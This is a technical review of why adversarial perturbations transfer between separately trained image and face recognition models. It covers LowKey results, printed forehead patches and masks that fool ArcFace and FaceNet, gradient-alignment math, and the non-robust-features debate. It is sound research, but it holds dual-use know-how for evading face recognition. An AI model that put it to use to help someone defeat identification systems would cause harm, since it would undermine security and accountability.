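| The source itself | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
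| Other models of the same family | 12.2% | 1.9% | 32.7% | 25.3% |
| Models of the other family | 31.2% | 5.2% | 55.2% | 45.2% |

Measured by rank-1 accuracy, the attack transfers almost perfectly, even across families. With the weaker perturbation, models from the other family still place the right person in the top 50 more than half the time. Cherepanova and colleagues think LowKey does slightly worse on UMDFaces because the gallery is much smaller, so there are fewer strangers to push the right person out of the top 50. The order of the three groups is the same in every column.

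### Reading the matrix by family, depth and head

Averages over groups of model pairs can mislead because, as Mamede and colleagues warn, pairs that differ in one respect often differ in others too. They therefore compare only pairs that are alike in everything else. The LowKey matrix allows the same kind of comparison. The average rank-50 accuracy after the attack is 10% when source and target differ only in depth, 12% when they differ only in the head, and 29% when they differ only in the backbone family. Changing the backbone family therefore weakens the attack far more than changing the depth or the head.

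Attacks computed on deeper models transferred better, and deeper models were also harder to fool. Excluding white-box results, attacks computed on 152-layer models left 18% of people recognisable, compared with 28% for attacks computed on 50-layer models. When attacked, the 152-layer models still recognised 26% of people, and the 50-layer models recognised 20%.

The evidence on heads is less clear. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between models with the same head, but across families the difference is small, with 30% of attacked images still recognised when the heads match and 32% when they differ. The target's head explains part of the pattern, since models with CosFace were harder to fool (26% still recognised) than models with ArcFace (20%). The source's head made a large difference among the IR models, where attacks computed with CosFace left 14% of images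 recognisable and those computed with ArcFace left 35%, but not among the ResNets, where both figures were about 22%.

Comparisons between sources need caution because LowKey has no fixed perturbation budget. It balances the change in the embedding against a penalty for visible differences, so perturbations may be larger for one source model than for another. Comparisons along a row avoid this problem because every target in a row receives the same altered photographs. In seven of the eight rows, each of the other models in the source's family recognised fewer people than any model in the other family. Larger perturbations therefore do not fully explain the family effect.

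### Transfer has a direction

Swapping source and target can change the result greatly. When the IR-50 model with ArcFace was the source, the IR-152 model with CosFace still recognised 35.2% of people. In the reverse direction, the IR-50 model recognised 2.8%. For 16 of the 28 pairs of models, the two directions differ by more than 10 percentage points. For the two 152-layer ResNets, the rates are almost equal, at 7.6% and 7.1%.

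Larger perturbations from some sources may explain part of this, but other experiments also found that transfer depends on which model is the source and which is the target. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* compared 18 classifiers of everyday photographs and found that perturbations computed on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, while those computed on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG models.

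A perturbation may transfer better in one direction than the other partly because models differ in how strongly they respond to small pixel changes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives an upper limit on the damage a transferred perturbation can do. The limit depends partly on how closely the two models' gradients align and partly on the size of the target's gradient. The alignment is the same whichever model is the source, but the size of the target's gradient changes when the models swap roles. Suppose the gradients of models A and B partly align, but B's similarity score moves twice as much as A's for the same pixel change. With equal perturbation budgets, an attack from A to B then does about twice as much damage as an attack from B to A.

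*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) tested this on pairs of LeNet models, small, early convolutional networks. Transfer was much more even between the two directions when the models' gradients were similar in size. Cherepanova and colleagues' results fit this account but do not test it, because the matrix does not include gradient sizes.

Because of these differences, researchers have to report both the source and the target of a transfer result. Mamede and colleagues separately score each of the 3,540 ordered pairs formed from their 60 detectors. A single average over all sources would also hide how much better an attacker could do by choosing the best source for each image.

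### A patch that worked better on the target

Perturbations usually have a weaker effect on the target than on the source. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) reports the opposite for a grey patterned patch worn on the forehead. A program built the patch without using gradients. It started from a blank rectangle, repeatedly generated random soft-edged blobs, and added the one that most reduced the similarity ArcFace computed between photographs of the same person. This took 10,000 to 20,000 similarity queries.

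Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera. The models compared each video frame with the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs and ten reference photographs of each participant. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63.4% of frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified the wearer in 92.0% of frames indoors and 96.0% outdoors.

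The patch may exploit a weakness that both models share, or FaceNet may be so fragile that almost anything on the forehead would confuse it. The video results don't show which explanation is right, because Kaznacheev and colleagues give no error rates for the same people without a patch. The definition of the attack success rate requires leaving out frames that FaceNet would have misjudged anyway, and this can't be done without those error rates.

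Their tests on digital photographs are more informative because they include unoptimised patches. In these tests, an attack succeeds if the similarity between two photographs of the same person falls below the threshold.

| Forehead patch | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Patch optimised on ArcFace | 80.7% | 86.4% |

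Pasting in another person's forehead, without optimisation, fooled FaceNet in 68.2% of cases. The optimised patch had a higher success rate than the pasted forehead on both models, by 75 points on ArcFace but only 18 on FaceNet.

Kaznacheev and colleagues also tried a colour patch, a patch that didn't have to be symmetrical, and a patch found without restarting the search. These fooled ArcFace in 58% to 70% of cases, so the optimisation clearly worked on the source model. On FaceNet they succeeded in 58.2% to 68.7% of cases, about the same as the other person's forehead, or worse. Most of the final patch's success on FaceNet therefore seems to come from that model's fragility. The extra 18 points, and a similar 23-point gain on the CelebA photographs, suggest that a smaller part comes from a weakness the models share.

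FaceNet was also the easier model to dodge in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. They computed perturbations on IR152 and on MobileFace, using seven attacks on each. In every case, more of the altered photographs dodged FaceNet than dodged the other model that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

FaceNet's threshold may partly explain why it is vulnerable to dodging. Parlayıcı and colleagues held false acceptances at 1% on aligned crops, which set the threshold at 0.47 for FaceNet and 0.18 for IR152. A higher threshold makes dodging easier but impersonation harder. When they reran DiffAM for impersonation, it succeeded in only 11.5% of attempts on FaceNet, compared with 28% to 46% on the other three models. A model that is vulnerable to dodging can therefore be comparatively hard to fool by impersonation.

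## Why one model's gradient is a poor guide to another

An attacker who computes a perturbation on a downloaded model uses that model's gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each colour value. For small changes, the effect on the target model's similarity score is roughly the sum of each change multiplied by the matching entry in the target's own gradient. Because the two models were trained separately, their gradients differ. Some changes that lower the similarity score on the downloaded model therefore raise it on the target, which cancels part of the effect of the other changes.

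### Counting the signs that agree

Let *g* be the gradient of the source's similarity and *h* the gradient of the target's. The one-step sign method changes the photograph by −ε sign(*g*), so the target's similarity changes by

$$\Delta s_{\text{target}}\approx\sum_i h_i\,\delta_i=-\varepsilon\sum_i h_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

Where *hᵢ* and *gᵢ* have the same sign, the product in the sum is |*hᵢ*|, and the change lowers the target's similarity as intended. Where the signs differ, the product is −|*hᵢ*| and the change raises it. Let *p* be the share of the target's total absolute gradient, Σ|*hᵢ*|, that belongs to colour values whose signs agree. These values contribute *p* of the total and the others take away 1 − *p*, which leaves

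$$\Delta s_{\text{target}}\approx-(2p-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|h_i|$$

An attacker with full access to the target would use the signs of the target's own gradient and lower the similarity by ε Σ|*hᵢ*|. The transferred perturbation therefore has 2*p* − 1 times the effect of this white-box attack. It has the full effect if every sign agrees, no effect if *p* is one half, and makes the photograph match better if *p* is below one half. The same factor applies to impersonation.

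In the earlier four-pixel example, the source's gradient was (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and the budget was 0.1. The change (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) lowered the similarity from 0.38 to 0.26, below the threshold of 0.30. Suppose a second model has the same threshold and also starts at 0.38, but its gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2). The same change alters its similarity by

$$-0.05+0.03+0.02-0.02=-0.02$$

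The similarity falls only to 0.36, so the photograph still matches. The signs agree on the first and fourth pixels, which account for 0.7 of the target's total absolute gradient of 1.2. So *p* is 0.583, and the perturbation lowers the similarity by one sixth of the 0.12 that a white-box attack would.

The similarity has to fall by 0.08, two thirds of 0.12, to break the match. With a budget of 0.1, that would require a *p* of about 0.83. With *p* at 0.583, the attacker would have to raise the budget to 0.4, which is 40% of the pixel range. A white-box attack would need a budget of only 0.067.

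### What chance agreement would achieve

If the two gradients were unrelated, their signs would agree at each colour value with probability one half. With *n* equally weighted colour values, 2*p* − 1 would typically be about 1/√*n* in size, or about 0.5% for the 37,632 values of a face crop. A perturbation from an unrelated model would therefore have no more effect than random noise of the same strength, and would be as likely to raise the similarity as to lower it.

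Chance can have a somewhat larger effect with real gradients, because some entries are much larger than others and neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradients. If signs agreed or disagreed in blocks of 100 values, the typical effect would be about 5%, but increases and decreases would still cancel out over many photographs.

Perturbations transfer between face models much too well for the models' gradients to be unrelated. Yang and colleagues found that one-step dodging on ArcFace with full access took a median budget of about 2 out of 255. If the effect grew in proportion to the budget, a perturbation from an unrelated model would need about 194 times that budget, or 388, which is more than the whole range of a pixel. But in Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests on whole photographs, perturbations with a budget of 16 dodged an unfamiliar model 59.6% of the time.

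However, the gradients don't have to agree strongly for a perturbation to transfer. If a white-box attack needs a budget of 2, a transferred perturbation with a budget of 16 needs only one eighth of the white-box effect, or a *p* of 0.56. This comparison is rough, because the two groups used different photographs and thresholds, and Parlayıcı and colleagues computed each perturbation on three models in repeated steps. But it shows how gradients that agree only slightly more than chance can still produce a lot of transfer at large budgets. The agreement may come from non-robust features that separately trained models share.

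### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues derived a similar result for a budget that limits the overall length of the perturbation. The best change is then proportional to the source's gradient, and its effect on the target, as a share of the white-box effect, is

$$R=\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, the usual measure of gradient alignment. It can differ from 2*p* − 1. In the four-pixel example, the cosine is 0.41 and 2*p* − 1 is 0.17. Both models respond most to the first pixel, and in the same direction. A proportional change is therefore largest at that pixel, while the sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, including those where the two gradients have opposite signs.

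The first measurements on large image classifiers had already found that gradients from different models barely align. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The average cosine between gradients from different networks ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, which they described as almost orthogonal. These values are still above chance, because unrelated gradients for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for such networks, would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reported an average cosine of 0.024 between source models and unseen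 models.

Large perturbations transferred well despite these small cosines. The table averages Liu and colleagues' results over the five sources. It gives the root mean square size of the change, on the 0 to 255 scale, and the share of photographs that the models still classified correctly.

| Change to the photograph | Size | Source still correct | Other models still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% | 92% |
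| Repeated steps, large | about 23 | 0% | 20% |
| One step, proportional to the gradient | about 23 | 3% | 18% |
| One step, signs only | about 23 | 7% | 27% |
| Random noise | about 24 | – | 77% (all five models) |

The small perturbations always fooled the network they were computed from but rarely fooled another. The large ones fooled the other networks about 80% of the time, far more often than random noise did. But even the large ones made another network give a chosen wrong label for only 0 to 4% of photographs.

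Alignment at the original photograph may not explain all of this. With a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation of size 23 should affect the target about as much as a perturbation of size 0.5 along the target's own gradient. Perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled every source model, but Liu and colleagues did not look for the smallest size that worked, so 0.5 might have been enough for many photographs.

### Does better alignment produce more transfer?

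To test their theory, Demontis and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They ran the experiment ten times, each time training the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and testing on another 1,000. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks. Each had a simpler and a more complex version, which differed mainly in regularisation, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In conference slides, Demontis counts eight source models and twelve targets across the whole project.

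When two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to doing as much damage as white-box attacks. Both correlations were statistically significant. The simpler models were also better sources for each type of model, even when they had only a fifth of the training images. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to how much the source's loss changes when the model is trained on a different sample of images. An attack on a complex model can end at a peak in the loss that exists only because of the particular images used for training.

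They also used Labeled Faces in the Wild, but only for attacks that corrupt the training data, against classifiers that had to tell one person from five others. Their results on faces therefore don't measure how perturbations transfer between modern face recognition models.

A correlation between gradient alignment and transfer can't rule out that some other similarity between the models causes both. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) comes closer to a causal test. It trained 16 pairs of LeNet models on handwritten digits, eight pairs to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median success rate of transferred attacks was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. This training could also have changed other properties of the models, but such a large gap would be hard to explain if alignment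 didn't matter.

Two experiments from 2026 fit the theory less well. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size, trained from different random starting points, had an average gradient cosine of −0.08. Half of the perturbations still transferred between them at a fixed budget, although the theory predicts no transfer at a negative cosine if the models are linear and the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. The 50% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 24 outcomes.

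The other experiment tested detectors of attacks on power systems. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment and the damage from transferred perturbations (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). But it later traced the differences in damage to a poorly fitted source model, so there may have been no real effect for alignment to predict. Both results are reminders that alignment at the starting point doesn't account for everything that affects transfer, but neither is strong enough to outweigh the LeNet test.

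### The gradient changes along the way

The factor 2*p* − 1 assumes that the target's similarity follows a straight line from the original photograph to the altered one. If the target's gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the error of this approximation is at most

$$\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Doubling the size of a perturbation doubles the effect predicted by a linear approximation but quadruples the possible error. A perturbation with a larger predicted effect is therefore guaranteed to work better on the target only if the step is small enough. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) relies on a similar condition to prove that its method beats a simpler one on an unseen model, and the proof covers only a single step.

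In ordinary networks, the gradient can change direction sharply after a tiny change to the image. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added random noise of at most one step out of 255 to ImageNet photographs and compared each model's gradient before and after. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.90 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but 0.64 for ResNet-50 and only 0.36 for Swin-B, another transformer. Swin-B's gradient is therefore a poor guide even to its own gradient a tiny distance away, and a transfer attack with a budget of 16 steps moves the image much further than that.

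Perturbations often transfer better from smoother source models. Jiang and Chen tested transfer to Swin-B from ResNet-50 models that had gone through different amounts of adversarial training, or training on perturbed images so that small changes have less effect.

| Budget in the source's training (out of 255) | Gradient consistency under slight noise | Transfer success on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
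| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.65 | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 88.4% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 44.4% |

Adversarial training with a very small budget steadied the gradient and more than doubled the success rate. But between training budgets of 0.5 and 4, transfer fell by 26 percentage points while the gradient stayed almost as steady. A steady gradient is therefore not enough, because it also has to point in a direction that works on the target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) suggests that this happens because adversarial training makes the source model smoother, but too much of it makes the model's gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. The paper derives a lower bound on transfer that rises with both smoothness and gradient similarity.

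*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) derives an upper limit on transfer from the similarity of the two models' gradients, the size of the gradients and the smoothness of each model. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a limit on the target's resistance from the attack's success on the source models, the difference between source and target models, and how sharply the attack's success depends on the exact perturbation. If slight changes to a perturbation make it fail on the source, a small difference between the models is enough to make it fail on the target. These limits help explain which properties affect transfer, but an attacker can't use them to predict the success rate on an unknown model, because that requires knowing how the model differs from the source.

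### Overfitting to the source

When an attacker repeats the gradient step, each new gradient also comes from the source model. The later steps exploit the source's response to an already altered photograph, and the target may respond to that photograph quite differently. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that learns the peculiarities of its training data. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) gives overfitting as the reason basic gradient attacks often transfer poorly.

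In Liu and colleagues' tests, taking more steps improved the attack on the source network but not on the others. With perturbations of the same size, 100 repeated steps fooled the source on every photograph, while a single proportional step fooled it on 97%. The other networks still classified 20% of photographs correctly after the 100 steps and 18% after the single step. Most of that small difference comes from attacks that used GoogLeNet as the source, so it doesn't establish that one step is generally better.

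One can think of the source model's gradient as the sum of a part that other models share and a part specific to the source. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), drawing on earlier analysis, places the source-specific part mostly in patterns that vary quickly from pixel to pixel, and argues that repeated sign steps let this part accumulate. The sign method makes the problem worse because, where the gradient is close to zero, a small source-specific part can decide the direction of a full step. Most remedies average the gradient over altered copies of the photograph or over several models, so that the source-specific parts partly cancel.

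Jiang and Chen tested whether sign agreement at the original photograph is enough to predict the result of a ten-step attack. They ran the same attack with and without random resizing at each step, then looked at the photographs for which resizing changed the outcome on the target. The change in sign agreement at the original photograph did not help identify these photographs for any of the eight source-target pairs. The average agreement along the attack's path helped for all eight, but only modestly, with a median correlation of 0.22. A related measure, how close the target came to a wrong answer over the ten steps, reached a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between photographs.

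### Distance to the threshold

With *s* as the target's similarity before the attack and τ as its threshold, the straight-line condition for dodging is

$$(2p-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|h_i|\ \ge\ s-\tau$$

If the second model in the four-pixel example had started at 0.31 instead of 0.38, the drop of 0.02 would have been enough. So a transferred attack can succeed on a photograph that was already close to failing, even if the two models' gradients barely align.

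An attacker who stops as soon as a perturbation fools the source model leaves no margin for its weaker effect on the target. In *FlyHack*, perturbations just large enough to fool their source transferred between the fly models 15% of the time, while those made with a larger, fixed budget transferred 61% of the time. For convolutional networks of the same size, the rates were 29% and 50%, so the choice of budget changed which group appeared to transfer better.

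In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much further a perturbation of a handwritten digit must go to fool a second neural network as well as the first. They moved each image in a direction that fooled the first network, whose answer changed after an average distance of 1.64, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second network's answer changed within about 0.32 of the same point on average. The perturbations in the experiment had a length of 5, far more than was needed to fool both networks. Even for a network with adversarial training, the average gap was only 0.63.

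A larger perturbation can also move an image beyond the region where only the source model is wrong. Liu and colleagues mapped how five networks labeled altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish, and found a small region close to the original where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label. Further out, the borders of the regions where each network answered correctly lay close together. The map covers only one photograph and a two-dimensional slice of the possible changes to it, but it is consistent with the difference they found between small and large perturbations.

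### Two models can share weaknesses that one gradient misses

A single perturbation can fool both models even when their gradients are poorly aligned. If the gradients are perpendicular, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a perturbation limited in overall length keeps 71% of its white-box effect on both models. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* also uses the half-angle between the gradients in its upper limit. But an attacker needs both gradients to find the halfway direction. An attacker with only the source's gradient can't tell which of the countless perpendicular directions is the target's.

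Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations of a single image that were at right angles to one another and each followed the source model's gradient closely enough to change its answer. If each must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, at most 1/α² of them can exist, so a required cosine of 0.2 allows up to 25. For one pair of simple digit networks, they found an average of 44 that fooled the source, of which 25 also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2, and the source's gradient alone did not show which 2 would fool the target.

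Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial noise without sharing a direction of perturbation that fools both. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit images on which perturbations failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, although attackers could fool each model directly.

### Evidence from face models

There appears to be no published measurement of gradient alignment between deep face recognition models. Making one would take only one backward pass per model and photograph, with no attack. The cosines from ImageNet classifiers are not a reliable substitute, because face crops are aligned so that the same facial features fall on nearly the same pixels, and face recognition models compare embeddings instead of choosing among everyday objects. Both differences could make the gradients agree more.

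Some papers on face attacks compare gradients by eye. *Sibling-Attack* (2023) shows gradient maps from its attack beside maps from the target model and argues that both concentrate on similar facial regions. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) shows that the regions a model responds to most keep changing as the attack adds noise. This fits the account of overfitting, since later steps of the attack follow a different map from the one it started with. Neither kind of picture gives a value for the cosine or *p*.

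The closest numerical evidence comes from *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), which blacked out the pixels that mattered most to one face model. This lowered the similarity score on every model tested, and the drop tended to be largest on the original model and on another with the same backbone. The models therefore depend on some of the same areas, but their gradients may still differ there. For example, two models might both rely on the eyebrows, yet brightening the same pixel could raise the similarity score on one and lower it on the other.

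*Adversarial Mask* (2021) measured how much of an attack's effect carries over to other face models, using an optimised pattern printed on a face mask. A pattern computed on MagFace lowered the average similarity to 0.065 on MagFace itself, but only to 0.255 on ArcFace and 0.20 on CosFace. Without a mask the average similarity was about 0.7, and masks printed with an ordinary face lowered it to about 0.45 just by covering part of the wearer's face. If 0.45 is a fair baseline for all three models, the pattern itself lowered the similarity by 0.385 on MagFace, 0.195 on ArcFace and 0.25 on CosFace, so about half to two thirds of its effect carried over. This is far above chance, but we can't use these figures to estimate *p* for faint noise, because a bold pattern over half the face changes the picture too much for the straight-line formula to apply.

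*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) compared gradients from different models in attacks on software meant to hide who is in a photograph. The attacks made traces of the original identity survive. Gradients from ElasticFace, CosFace and AdaFace had the strongest effect. Gradients from FaceNet and from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet rather than face recognition had only a minor effect. The paper suggests that attacks work better when the model supplying the gradient and the attacked system measure similarity between faces in a similar way.

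## What separately trained models have in common

Gradients from separately trained image classifiers barely align, yet large perturbations made to fool one model fool others far more often than random noise does. The simplest explanation is that the models learned some of the same things from similar data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression classifiers that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using different sets of images and ended up with similar weights. The gradient of such a classifier's score is its weights, so a perturbation that fools one will usually fool the other.

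Nobody can compare the weights of two deep networks so directly, but the networks may still respond to the same patterns in an image.

### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to average 0 over the dataset. Suppose there are two classes, with the label *y* equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

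$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]>0$$

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it favor the wrong class. Suppose a robust feature measures the shape of the ears and averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs. If a perturbation can change it by at most 0.1, the average cat still scores at least 0.7. A non-robust feature measures a faint texture in the fur and averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. If a perturbation can change it by 0.5, an attacker can lower the average cat's score to −0.2, which counts as evidence for a dog.

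Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, so a network will use an animal's fur texture as readily as its ears if the texture helps. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this explains why perturbations can transfer between models. Networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network also reverses it for the others. These patterns could account for the small part of the gradient that different models share.

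### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that seem mislabelled to a person. They picked a wrong class for each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary trained network choose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

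They picked the wrong class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog became a cat, for example. They repeated both on a reduced set of ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
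| Perturbed, wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives lower accuracy than random labels, but it is the stronger test. Under that rule, a network that learned from the visible content would call every dog a cat and get nearly every test photograph wrong, so the correct answers must come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of cats. With random labels, the perturbations could also have strengthened visible features slightly. Gabriel Goh raised this objection, and the same team accepts it in its replies to critics (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*), but it doesn't apply to the fixed rule.

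Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Networks trained normally on these images resisted attacks fairly well, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the data.

Their evidence on transfer itself is thinner. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, computed on a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. One would expect this if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, but it is a correlation across only five designs.

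### Accidents of a single model

A perturbation could also exploit a flaw that exists in only one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255. He trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting points and looked for changes that made the first network choose a given wrong class while the other ten still answered correctly. He then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the fixed-rule experiment.

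| Result | Ordinary perturbations | Perturbations built for one network |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fool a new network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on them, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on them, labels shifted by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The special perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but almost never fooled a new one. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned only to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Nakkiran concluded that many such flaws exist, although standard attacks mostly find useful features.

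He also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He generated all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, classified almost every test image differently after a shift of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

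Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, and the original paper leaves room for other causes. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because new networks also learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. This seems right, since both sets of experiments link transfer to patterns that are useful on real images, though the two sides disagree about how much of a model's vulnerability is accidental. However, Nakkiran selected his perturbations for their failure on ten other networks, so their failure on an eleventh is less surprising than it may seem.

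Engstrom and colleagues also say that networks trained on the fixed-rule images follow the hidden patterns more than the visible content, but Nakkiran's figures weaken this claim. With ordinary perturbations and a cap on the change to each pixel, Nakkiran's networks followed the visible content more (40.4% against 23.7%). With a cap on the overall length of the change, they followed the hidden patterns slightly more (33.2% against 27.3%).

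Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on test photographs, and used it to relabel the training set. He kept only the 18,768 photographs it mislabeled, with its labels and no perturbations. A new network trained on these photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, so the second can partly reconstruct it.

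Engstrom and colleagues answer that this is still learning from useful features. If the first network labels a horse on green grass as a frog because many frogs appear against green, the second learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs. They also point out that the labels on Nakkiran's special perturbations matched the original network's output just as well, yet new networks learned nothing useful from them, so the content of the images matters as well as agreement with a trained network. Wallace's experiment still shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any attack, so the relabelling experiment alone is weak evidence about how perturbations work.

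### When the data make transfer likely

Tramèr and colleagues had studied the question geometrically two years earlier. Random mixtures of the perpendicular directions they had found for two simple digit-recognition networks fooled the source network 99% of the time and the second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%. The shared weakness is therefore a broad region around each image, which an attacker can enter from many directions.

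These very different kinds of model also had nearly the same decision boundaries in directions unrelated to attacks. Moving a digit towards the nearest real digit of another class changed a logistic regression classifier's answer after a distance of about 4. The answers of a support vector machine and a neural network changed within a distance of 1 of that point.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that transfer must occur for some models. Their proof uses a perturbation that requires no source model. For handwritten 3s and 7s, *d* is half the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. The attack subtracts a multiple of *d* from a 3 or adds it to a 7. The other digit is sometimes faintly visible in the result.

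The proof treats a classifier as a set of layers that turn the image into a list of values φ(*x*), followed by a weighted sum, *w* · φ(*x*) + *b*. The perturbation fools the classifier on at least some images if two conditions hold. First, the weights *w* must align closely enough, relative to the classifier's error rate, with the direction that separates the two classes' average values of φ. Second, shifting the pixels along *d* must move φ(*x*) mostly along that same direction. The guarantee is weak, but it depends on the data and on how the layers treat one direction, so it covers any two classifiers that meet the conditions.

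In tests, the shift lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network didn't meet the second condition, and its accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

Tramèr and colleagues built a set of digit images on which perturbations failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. They altered two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit, but neither pixel is informative alone. A linear classifier adds up pixels separately and can't use the product, so it still has to rely on the shape of the digit. A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels, so it relies on the product.

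Before the alteration, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, an ordinary gradient perturbation fooled the linear classifier and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. An attacker had to add the two perturbations together to fool both, because the classifiers relied on different patterns. The dataset is artificial, and the experiment doesn't establish how often real models differ this much.

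### One perturbation, two different errors

Even when a perturbation fools both models, they may give different wrong answers. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) distinguished cases where the two models make the same mistake from cases where they make different ones. If the source network classifies a perturbed cat as a dog, the target makes the same mistake by answering "dog" and a different mistake by answering "frog". They tested networks on three image datasets with ten classes each.

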